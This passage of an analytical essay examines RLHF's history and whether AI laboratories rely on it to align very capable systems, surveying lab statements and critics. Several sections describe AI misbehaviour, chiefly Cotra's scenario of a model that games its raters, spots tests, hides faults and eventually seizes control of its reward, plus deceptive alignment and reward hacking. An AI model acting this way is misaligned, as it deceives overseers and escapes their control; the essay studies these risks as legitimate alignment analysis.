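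Leike and colleagues also wrote that success was not guaranteed, that nobody should understand the paper as a plan which would achieve alignment if carried out, and that its purpose was to identify research questions that would show "whether or not reward modeling is a scalable solution to alignment". These are almost exactly the words in dispute, but here they pose a question. Critics can fairly say that several of RLHF's developers proposed something close to RLHF as a candidate for a scalable solution and considered it the most promising direction to explore. The paper does not support the stronger charge that they expected unaided raters to be enough.

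Leike and colleagues put reward modelling at the centre of the solution they hoped to reach, with AI assistance extending it to harder tasks. Their proposal also fits imperfectly with the idea that RLHF was only a first step towards other methods. They used the phrase "stepping stone" about imitation learning, which they thought might produce AI research assistants that could help with other alignment work.

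### Language models and Christiano's later account

OpenAI's next two RLHF papers were about language models, and both treated RLHF as something to build on. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human preferences. They argued that natural language is particularly important when an AI system has to communicate with people to help them supervise it, and cited the proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarise text, partly because of longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. They wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people can't easily judge the output, for instance by training AI systems to help with the evaluation.

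In 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so weren't interested in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to change this. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

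Christiano then planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and an early version of amplification around the end of that year. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to start with RLHF, then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which completed its first language-model project in 2019.

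After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. The team improved the method in the summarisation paper until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members began applying it to them. Others worked on simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of the problem. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the team. When Filan (2021) introduced Christiano on a podcast that December, he similarly said that Christiano had researched alignment at OpenAI and eventually run its language model alignment team.

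The older documents support the main points of this account. Christiano's essays and the January 2017 slides show that he was interested in stronger methods before the RLHF paper and saw the cost of feedback as an obstacle to studying them. The debate paper shows that Irving had a way to go beyond RLHF in mind by May 2018. Both had these plans before critics started attacking RLHF.

But the 2017 paper does not mention Christiano's plan to use RLHF as a basis for studying harder problems. Someone who read only that paper would learn that human feedback had become affordable, and that it might one day help powerful AI systems serve complex human values. The warning about systems that trick their evaluators was in OpenAI's announcement, and the arguments about very capable systems were in Christiano's essays. His account is also a better guide to his own reasons for working on RLHF than to those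 of his co-authors at DeepMind, some of whom later proposed a version of RLHF with AI assistance as a possible solution to alignment.

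## What AI laboratories have said about RLHF since 2022

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all trained their products with RLHF, but in their main statements since 2022 none has claimed that unaided human ratings would be enough to align systems much more capable than people. OpenAI wrote twice that it did not expect them to be enough. Anthropic described one scenario in which existing techniques were already largely sufficient, but did not say it was likely. The companies' statements and actions don't always match, so it is harder to establish what they would do if a very capable system arrived before a better method did.

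### OpenAI from InstructGPT to Superalignment

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The main training run used about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. The researchers reported that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

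"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, was more careful about future systems. It described "general and scalable methods that work for future AI systems" as the aim of OpenAI's research programme, not as a description of RLHF. It called RLHF "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems", citing debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. It also acknowledged that working on current models had the disadvantage of not directly addressing problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but said this work let researchers learn quickly what worked and what didn't.

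The experiment did little to test RLHF on those problems. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise. This was a sensible way to keep guesses out of the training data, but it meant that the paper mostly tested RLHF where raters thought they could judge. Even there, two raters agreed only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with similar accuracy (72%).

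InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages and answered some questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. The researchers found this encouraging because people can't supervise a model on every task, but they said more research was needed to learn how well this generalization would hold as capabilities increased. They described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

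Five months later, in the August 2022 post that called RLHF a core building block, OpenAI wrote, "We don't expect RL from human feedback to be sufficient to align AGI". Raters could judge well enough most of the work that OpenAI's customers wanted, but would not be able to judge a task such as finding every flaw in a large codebase.

Another part of OpenAI's approach was to train AI systems to help people evaluate AI output. OpenAI had already found that people spotted 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. The last part was to train AI systems to do alignment research. OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would scale indefinitely, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and thought it could probably build one useful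 enough to advance the field substantially "without fundamentally new alignment ideas".

Critics could find stronger support in that phrase than in anything OpenAI wrote about RLHF alone. It suggests that OpenAI expected RLHF, improved with AI assistance, to be enough to reach an automated researcher, which it hoped would help with the rest of the alignment problem. The post acknowledged this plan's weakness, which was that the least capable system able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it were not properly aligned.

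In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* was more definite than the company's 2022 statement, but about a more distant target. After naming RLHF as an example, it said that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" and called for scientific and technical breakthroughs. A footnote explained that OpenAI had chosen the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. OpenAI's earlier doubts about RLHF concerned AGI, which it expected to reach first.

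OpenAI set up a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems within four years. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the previous alignment team had joined, and that this was the largest investment in alignment ever made.

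The team lasted less than one of its planned four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Inkeybit's *OpenAI safety philosophy guide* quotes Leike as writing that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities. OpenAI had announced that its main alignment technique would not work on superintelligence and had created the team to find something better. Its closure shows that a company's public disclaimer is a poor guide to how much sustained effort will follow, but not that the research stopped or that OpenAI had changed its mind about RLHF.

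### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's early work on RLHF was about the assistants of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the training improved language models on almost all of the benchmarks used and did not interfere with specialised skills such as Python programming. The researchers updated the models about once a week with new human comparisons.

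They also found that, during training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore requires about four times the divergence. Engineers can use this relationship to help forecast a training run, but not to judge whether the answers are really improving, because it describes only predicted reward.

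Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model grades outputs against written principles, are "already largely sufficient for alignment". In the intermediate one, avoiding catastrophe takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

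Anthropic thought a wide range of scenarios plausible, including some in which something close to RLHF would be enough. It said that counting on this would be unwise, and that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios.

It is unclear what evidence could settle the matter. Anthropic said that if its research went well, it expected its models to look aligned even on very hard tests. This could mean that alignment was easy, or that the models were deceptively aligned and had learned to pass the tests. RLHF's success with chatbots fits both explanations. Anthropic hoped to tell them apart through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, and called this a big, risky bet.

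*Core views* also used "scalable oversight" broadly enough to include RLHF. Anthropic wrote that the aim was to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision, and that RLHF and Constitutional AI already showed promise at this. But Anthropic thought much more could be done to make these techniques reliable with human-level systems, and believed that AI systems would ultimately have to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. In a policy memo a month later, Anthropic (2023) added that Constitutional AI was no substitute for robust testing before deployment.

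Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gives a more recent assessment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires training away faults they can easily detect. But he thinks alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this. This is his own view, but it leaves open the same range of possibilities that Anthropic described in 2023.

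### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's fullest statement in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human-level ability, and think it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. Supervision gets harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems their approach "does not rely purely on human overseers".

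In this approach, if a program can check the behaviour that developers want, they can use the result as the reward. If no program can check it but people recognise it when they see it, developers can use RLHF. When an output is too difficult for people to evaluate, an AI critic can point out mistakes, and when people can't tell whether the critic is right, a second AI system can argue against it, as in debate. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. An expert would need a very long time to check it all, but could quickly judge whether a few lines flagged by an AI critic contain a flaw.

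Shah and colleagues think that once developers have a good evaluation, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning may be enough to train on it. They want to replace the unaided rater, so they reject narrow RLHF for very capable systems but keep the broad version.

They also prepare for the training to fail. They cite evidence that this general kind of fine-tuning has a relatively shallow effect, and that training models to refuse harmful requests works mostly by changing the first few word fragments of an answer. Their second line of defence is to limit the AI system's access and monitor it constantly, as a company might do with an employee it doesn't trust. They describe the whole approach as "a roadmap rather than a solution".

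In the roadmap, Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers could quickly add to their current training, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. In the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. The roadmap does not include a demonstrated method for aligning superintelligence, and Google DeepMind does not claim to have one. The company's position has been fairly stable since. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their overall vision, and write that the team now concentrates more on getting its work into production.

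Shah and colleagues also distinguish their approach from OpenAI's. They would automate alignment research where they could to speed it up, but automation would not be their main goal.

### What training consists of now

The training that follows pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) now has more parts than it did for InstructGPT. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the fullest recent description of this training from a laboratory and distinguishes two main ways of training models to be aligned.

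In the first approach, a grader rewards the model for behaving well while the model learns to achieve goals through reinforcement learning. The grader, usually another AI system, checks the model's actions against a learned model of preferences or a written specification or constitution. Pachocki calls this a core part of making modern assistants. The second approach relies on what the model has learned from text. Developers write training documents that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards a well-behaved character it can already imitate.

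Most of the ingredients under discussion fit into this picture:

- **Human preferences.** *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes RLHF as a default ingredient in many training pipelines. It costs only a moderate amount, combines easily with other fine-tuning, and turns an erratic pretrained model into one that follows instructions.
- **AI feedback under written principles.** A model replaces or supplements the human raters. Grader and trainee can even begin as copies of the same model.
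- **Reasoning about a specification.** OpenAI introduced a version of this in December 2024 under the name deliberative alignment. The model studies examples in which it works out which written rules apply before answering, and then trains with an AI grader that has access to the rules.
- **Rewards that a program can check.** The model earns a reward when its code passes the tests or its answer to a mathematical problem matches the known one. Nobody has to judge the output.

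The companies don't publish how much each part contributes. Pachocki's remark that the grader is usually an AI system suggests that narrow RLHF is now a small part of OpenAI's alignment training, while broad RLHF is central. Program-checked rewards fall outside both senses. Training on documents that encourage good behaviour does too, because nobody evaluates the model's outputs during that training.

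Human ratings can still have an influence when no human is grading, because a preference model trained on people's comparisons reproduces their mistakes. So a company can stop using most of its narrow RLHF and still have the problem that made people doubt it.

Pachocki mentions RLHF by name only as having been "key to training early AI assistants". Another OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, discussed its limits in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory. He wrote that developers had arguably passed the point at which reliable human supervision could keep AI safe, but that alignment was still improving, so they had avoided a plateau "as RLHF runs out of steam". He connected this with models not showing much scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. Only a year earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had described telling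 good answers from bad ones as relatively easy for the time being.

If Barak is right, developers have already reached the limit that OpenAI predicted in 2022, and it did less damage than many people feared. But people can still judge much of what AI systems do, so alignment may have kept improving because developers can still rely on human judgment. Measured alignment could also improve while hidden problems remained. Barak acknowledged that alignment would be hard even to measure if models began to scheme. He also did not think current alignment was good enough to hand the problem over to an automated researcher, as OpenAI had hoped to do in 2022.

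How well AI-graded training works depends largely on whether good behaviour carries over to situations the grader never saw. Pachocki says that such training can be very effective in the average case but brittle outside it. His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

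*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. These OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and mixed a small share of them into ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of exploiting loopholes to get a high score, the resulting model did better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing. Training on health conversations alone also improved the model's behaviour on other subjects.

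When the researchers deliberately fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, its behaviour also deteriorated less than that of a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit may have come from reinforcement learning in general. The benchmark results are stronger evidence that good behaviour can spread from one subject to another. But a benchmark needs a judge, human or otherwise, that can recognise good behaviour, so these results don't show what happens on work that no available judge can evaluate.

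### Inferring a plan from practice

Critics have often inferred that because AI laboratories use RLHF, they must intend to use it to align very capable systems. This inference was never very strong, since a method can be in use everywhere without being anyone's long-term plan. It has become weaker for narrow RLHF, since AI systems now do much of the grading.

But a company can disclaim a method without having an alternative ready. Pachocki comes close to admitting this about the whole industry, writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave a similar assessment in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Reed (2026) summarises his view as being that the companies' plans might work, but that compelling evidence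 is missing for the period when AI surpasses human level.

Having an unproven plan is different from planning to rely on RLHF. The companies could sincerely intend to use debate and monitoring and still be wrong about how well they will work. Someone convinced that both will fail may conclude that RLHF is all the companies really have, but that is a judgement about the alternatives, not about what the companies intend.

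Staffing, computing budgets and release decisions are more informative than statements of intent, because they cost the company something.

| Evidence | Points towards relying on RLHF | Points towards another plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Alignment staff mostly improve ratings and reward models for current products | Lasting teams work on tasks that raters cannot judge |
| Computing | Alternatives get what is left after product training | Alternatives get a share that keeps pace with the company's growth |
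| Release decisions | Good ratings are enough to release a model | The company holds a model back because it cannot yet judge the model's work |

The public evidence on staffing is mixed. In a 2024 discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the company's safety staff said the teams working on AGI alignment and frontier safety had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI, which had already ended its Superalignment team, broke up another group, formed in September 2024, and moved its members to other roles.

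Yet OpenAI has also been hiring for related work. One job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, is for people who can feed the results of oversight back into training without making the oversight less reliable. Another, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, describes a team that looks for methods, mainly using reinforcement learning, that will keep models honest as they become more capable. One of the team's projects trains models to report the shortcomings of an answer they have just given. The closure of a team with "alignment" in its name is therefore weak evidence that the work has ended. The advertisements don't show how many people OpenAI hired or what resources they received, so they are also weak evidence of the work's scale.

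In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July of that year, to be used over four years. The pledge did not cover computing power it acquired later, so if its total grew tenfold in that time, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. The 20% figure alone therefore doesn't show how seriously OpenAI took an alternative to RLHF. Judging that would require knowing how much computing power the researchers actually used and how this compared with the amount used to make models more capable.

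Release decisions may be the hardest evidence to fake, since a company that holds back a model can lose customers and time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar decision about a model in limited use by OpenAI's own staff. The model, which was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods, behaved badly in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

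OpenAI was not relying on training alone, and it was willing to stop using a model for a while. But it acted after people had noticed the bad behaviour, which is the easier case. A company that expected its raters and AI graders to miss serious faults would have to hold a model back before anyone had seen it misbehave. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but does not say what evidence would prompt this.

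## Whether critics attack a plan that anyone holds

No leading laboratory has claimed that unaided human ratings would be enough to align very capable systems, so critics who attack RLHF for failing at this can seem to be attacking a plan that nobody holds. But the more careful critics are predicting what laboratories will do, whatever the laboratories believe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

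1. Laboratories align their models with RLHF.
2. Nothing better will be ready when they build systems whose work people cannot judge.
3. RLHF fails on such systems.
4. So laboratories that stay on their present course will build very capable systems that are not aligned.

An AI laboratory could agree with all of this criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that is pessimistic about alignment, even opens *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* with OpenAI's 2023 statement that its own techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

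The critics' argument only works if "RLHF" means the same thing throughout. If it means training in which people do the grading, it is easy to see why it would fail once they can't judge the output, but laboratories now leave much of the grading to AI systems. Laboratories certainly use RLHF in the broader sense that includes AI assistance, but it is less obvious that this must fail, because the assistance is supposed to help people judge. Critics can answer that AI graders will share the raters' blind spots, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

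A lot also depends on whether something better will be ready in time. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they become more capable. Having more time for this could matter a great deal. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers first had three years to work with near-human systems.

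### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra gave the most detailed version of the argument in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict what it will see next, then to imitate people, and finally uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human judgements.

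Cotra chose this method because it needed no new ideas. She thought that a team with the right neural network, enough computing power and enough money for raters could start straight away. She made three assumptions:

- **Racing forward.** Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, and doesn't stop before its models could defeat humanity.
- **The method scales far.** Training larger models on harder tasks in this way eventually produces systems that can advance science on their own.
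- **A naive safety effort.** Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations, but takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Magma's "naive" safety effort is careful. Its raters reward honest and ethical behaviour and penalise deception. When researchers find a fault, they change the training data or the rewards, retrain Alex, and test it on new opportunities to misbehave. They also hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to explain its choices, and invent situations that might lead it to do something bad. Cotra expects these measures to work, in the sense that Magma's researchers eventually can't devise a test that Alex fails.

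Cotra expects Alex to learn to do what scores well, because it would understand its own training and know things that its raters don't. It can read about machine learning, works in the field, and constantly deals with the people who grade it. She compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, Alex would probably have earned more reward by lying about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

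Suppose an approved answer scores 1, a rejected one scores 0, and raters are wrong about 1% of questions. A model that always gives the true answer averages 0.99. A model that can identify the raters' mistakes, and gives the answer they believe in those cases and the true answer in all others, averages 1. Halving the raters' mistakes raises the truthful model's average only to 0.995. The two models would tie only if raters made no mistakes, and even then training would not favour the truthful one.

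Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". She argues that Magma's precautions would change how Alex carries out the strategy but wouldn't stop it. If the raters were more thoughtful, Alex would have to find mistakes that those raters make. If Magma set up artificial temptations, Alex would have to work out which situations were tests. Penalising bad behaviour after the fact would teach Alex to avoid anything that people might later discover and punish.

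Cotra thinks the strategy would do limited damage in the laboratory, much like an ambitious employee's flattery and corner-cutting. In her scenario, Magma then puts hundreds of thousands of copies or more to work on research. The copies work much faster than people, who soon have to judge them by crude results such as profits. Eventually the copies could take over and control whatever determines their reward, because they would get more reward that way than by continuing to please people.

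Even if Alex doesn't care about reward, Cotra thinks it would probably still seek control, because most other goals are also easier to pursue without people in charge. She allows that Alex might want to help people, but a helpful Alex would have had to play the training game as well as any other to survive training, so its good behaviour would not show that it was helpful. If Magma caught and punished a failed attempt to seize power, the punishment might only teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

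The conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Cotra adopted the race and the naive safety effort only for the sake of argument. Her best guess was that AI would improve more slowly, with more specialised models and no clear line between training and use. She said that she was not claiming takeover was inherently very hard to avoid, and that she wasn't confident even of the conditional claim.

Cotra listed possible countermeasures, including feedback on a model's internal computation and advanced versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. She wanted researchers to see why this work was urgent. A critic who cites her as having shown that RLHF leads to takeover omits her most important condition, that developers don't take such countermeasures. Her argument also doesn't apply directly to a company that restricts its models' access and monitors them in case training has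 failed, as Google DeepMind proposes to do. But it is a reason for that company to check whether its precautions would work against a system that knows about them.

The most disputable step is the inference from "this strategy would earn the most reward" to "training will produce it". Training doesn't always find the best strategy, and honesty might be simpler to learn. Cotra replies in *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads* that optimists are claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short. She would be more confident in them if they could repeatedly predict such shortfalls in small experiments, for instance by predicting that a model will go towards purple objects because that behaviour is more natural for training to produce. This is a reasonable test, but pessimists also need to show that training would find a strategy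 whose advantage over honesty may be very small.

### Aschenbrenner's criticism of the improved plan

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leopold Aschenbrenner treated RLHF's failure to scale as something everyone working on it already acknowledged. He therefore said little about unaided raters and discussed what he took to be the laboratories' real plan. In his account, they would take RLHF and similar methods as far as possible, use better AI systems to help people supervise, and then use minimally aligned AGI to do alignment research when time was short.

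Aschenbrenner thought that this might work and was probably the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan. But he called it embarrassing that the field had nothing better, and said it should be "Plan B or Plan E". The plan depended on AI advancing slowly enough, and companies coordinating well enough, to fix problems along the way. He also expected that nobody would be able to tell whether a superhuman system was safe, so companies would have to either risk using it or hold back a system that might have been safe.

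He illustrated this with an imaginary GPT-7 that designs a more advanced AI system in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, using ideas far beyond current research. Its method for aligning the new system is also too complicated for people to check. They can ask GPT-7 whether the method works, but they can't tell whether the answer is honest. Automating alignment research therefore still leaves people to judge work they don't understand.

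Aschenbrenner was nonetheless optimistic about alignment itself, which he considered a solvable machine learning problem. He complained that too little effort was going into it. He estimated that about 300 people worked on technical alignment, compared with 100,000 or more machine learning researchers, and that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on scalable alignment. These figures are evidence of how little work the plan was getting in 2023, but not of whether it would fail. He also conceded, in the plan's favour, that science usually advances by trying things and correcting mistakes.

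OpenAI had published a plan much like the one Aschenbrenner described, so he was not attacking a straw man. His essay also counts against the view that moving beyond unaided raters answers the critics, because he had already allowed for that and was still worried.

### The straw-man charge

Buck Shlegeris doubted that many alignment researchers were seriously proposing narrow RLHF. In his 2022 post, he said that many people working on RLHF shared his concerns about it, citing OpenAI's emphasis on AI-assisted evaluation as an example. He called the naive plan a baseline for when people hadn't really tried, though not quite the worst plan he had heard anyone seriously propose.

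The developers' and laboratories' writings support Shlegeris. Most of them rejected the view that unaided ratings would align superintelligence, so a critic who says they held it is wrong about most of them.

Some critics supply the plan they attack. In *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satirical story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a scholar holds Decker captive, hits him with a club whenever he has an unwelcome thought, and then declares the problem solved. Decker favours solving AI problems as they arise, and Alexander asks why a method that wouldn't control Decker should control AI. He says he can only speculate, then imagines people beating AI systems with a club marked "RLHF" until they stop misbehaving. This is a fair guess, because anyone who intends to fix problems as they arise needs some way of fixing them, but in the story Alexander, not Decker, suggests RLHF.

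Critics can reply that a company can end up relying on RLHF by default, whatever its researchers think of it. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Alexander wrote that he would have worried less about RLHF's failures if the people involved had said they had a better technique waiting. His worry was reasonable, because the AI-assisted evaluation that OpenAI had already described was still a research plan.

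Cotra also had the impression that the naive plan had supporters outside the small field of alignment research. She wrote that many machine learning researchers thought takeover unlikely and expected the usual process of finding and training out bad behaviour to prevent it. This is close to believing that human feedback and ordinary testing are enough. She was reporting informal conversations and named nobody, so we can't tell how common the view was. Still, Shlegeris's remark about alignment researchers can be true even if many people building AI hold something like the naive view.

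Shlegeris himself accepted part of this argument. He thought AI labs would probably produce models that only looked aligned, and that these would fool some researchers and policymakers. A company whose models look aligned has less reason to pay for further alignment work.

The default argument is a forecast, though, so critics have to keep it up to date. A company that uses AI graders, monitors its models and pauses access when they misbehave is no longer following the naive plan. Critics need to explain why those measures would fail too, not just point out that the company still uses RLHF.

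### Whether RLHF solves outer alignment

A few people have defended something closer to the view that the critics attack. In a 2022 discussion of whether RLHF solves outer alignment, one participant estimated that it solved 80% of the problem and expected it to be part of the solution. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training target that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the further problem of getting the trained system to pursue that target. But the participant also said that RLHF did not solve problems where people themselves don't know the right answer, which are the problems in dispute for very capable systems.

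Another participant gave the backflip from the 2017 experiments as an example of success. Programmers would struggle to write a reward for a good backflip, but RLHF learned one from people's choices. An opponent answered that, by this standard, every advance in capability solves an alignment problem, and a larger language model solves the "pretend to be Barack Obama" problem. The comparison is not quite fair, because the difficulty with the backflip was specifying what people wanted, which is the concern of outer alignment.

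The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a more careful argument, which *Compendium of problems with RLHF* also quotes. He wrote that RLHF produces rewards that can withstand more optimization than earlier rewards could before causing unintended results. This is progress if withstanding optimization is what matters. A programmer's reward for StarCraft or an Atari game, for example, might have been good enough for that game but would have gone wrong in a more complicated setting.

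To see what this means, suppose that one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in a handwritten reward and gets the highest score. With a learned reward, only one output in a million does. If we generate many outputs at random and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance of ending up with an exploit is:

| Outputs searched | Handwritten reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
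| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The learned reward is much better for a system that searches through 10,000 outputs, but no better for one that searches through ten million. Ngo acknowledged this limit and said the main question was whether improved RLHF, along with techniques such as debate, could withstand anything like the optimization needed to automate most alignment research. So he defended RLHF as progress but did not claim it was enough.

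His opponent in the discussion replied that RLHF was no advance, because it was the old idea of giving a person a reward button without specifying when to press it. The term "reinforcement learning" came from animal training, where people give rewards in this way. The opponent quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about ten years earlier that a reward button works well as long as the AI cannot outwit its user, but later gives the AI a reason to pretend that the training has made it moral. Debate seemed to the opponent like a real advance, though it left much of the problem unsolved.

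The reply is right about the history, and Christiano had used a reward button as an example of what wouldn't scale. But it doesn't refute Ngo, because an old idea can produce better rewards once someone makes it work. The two sides were partly answering different questions, namely whether RLHF contains a new idea for supervising systems that can outwit us and how far its rewards can be trusted.

They also disagreed about how raters work. Ngo's opponent had described raters as online workers who thought for a few seconds. A researcher on WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, objected that its raters were generally graduates who worked from a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Collecting good data had taken about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the work on citations, which the model supplied to help raters. The opponent admitted that "seconds"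 was wrong but thought the conclusion stood, since people thinking for ten minutes still can't judge superhuman work. The WebGPT researcher was most interested in getting AI systems to help raters, as the main hope of keeping up with more capable models, so this too was a defence of RLHF in the broad sense.

### Belrose and Pope on controlling AI

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope came closer to saying that existing kinds of methods would be enough. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person or an animal. They also expected it to be easy to instil human values in AI systems, even if those systems thought too fast for people to supervise directly.

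Belrose and Pope's main reason was that training is a "white-box" process. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, can change every connection in the network. Parents and employers have no such access to a person's brain. Belrose and Pope argued that if a system were secretly plotting against its developers, training would tend to repurpose the parts of the network behind the plot to improve performance. Belrose later said the argument would apply to almost any system that developers aligned by white-box optimization, even if it did not resemble a language model.

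Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, answered that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that later learning doesn't necessarily erase it. He also argued that competition and failures to coordinate would keep takeover a serious danger even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution. This second objection challenges Pope and Belrose's low estimate of the overall risk, but not their technical claim.

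*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that being able to read and change a network's weights doesn't let people control what it thinks about. It also argues that techniques that shape the behaviour of less capable systems might not keep smarter ones under control, and that a smart enough system would not mistake a simulated chance to take over for a real one. Answering a different critic, Pope wrote that the "white box" argument was about what the training procedure can change, and had almost nothing to do with people being able to read the network.

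Pope's clarification also shows the argument's weakest point. Gradient descent can reach every connection, but it changes the network in whatever direction raises the reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from people's judgements. It will remove a plot that makes the answers worse or takes up capacity the system could use better. If a plot does very little of either during training, there is little pressure to remove it, and if deceiving raters earns approval, training favours keeping the deception.

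The AI researcher Sam Marks accepted many of Belrose and Pope's premises, including that developers have better control over a system's inputs and rewards than anyone has over a person's. He also agreed that human evolution is in many ways a misleading guide to how neural networks learn. Advantages like these make alignment easier, but we would need to know how much easier to get from a list of them to a figure of 1%.

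### Turner on scheming

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner thought it implausible that developers could simply scale up networks, train them on text, add a little RLHF, and get a system that schemes against them. He called reinforcement learning methods humanity's best current tools for alignment. But he said he was arguing only that some arguments for alignment being hard were bad, not that alignment is easy.

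One of his targets was the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. In the simplest version of the method, the system produces an answer y, and training changes its weights θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log q(y)

Here α is a fixed step size, R is the reward, and ∇ log q(y) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. The reward only sets how strongly training reinforces each answer. The formula doesn't require the system to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner concluded that Nick Bostrom was mistaken when he warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such systems would come to seek reward for its own sake.

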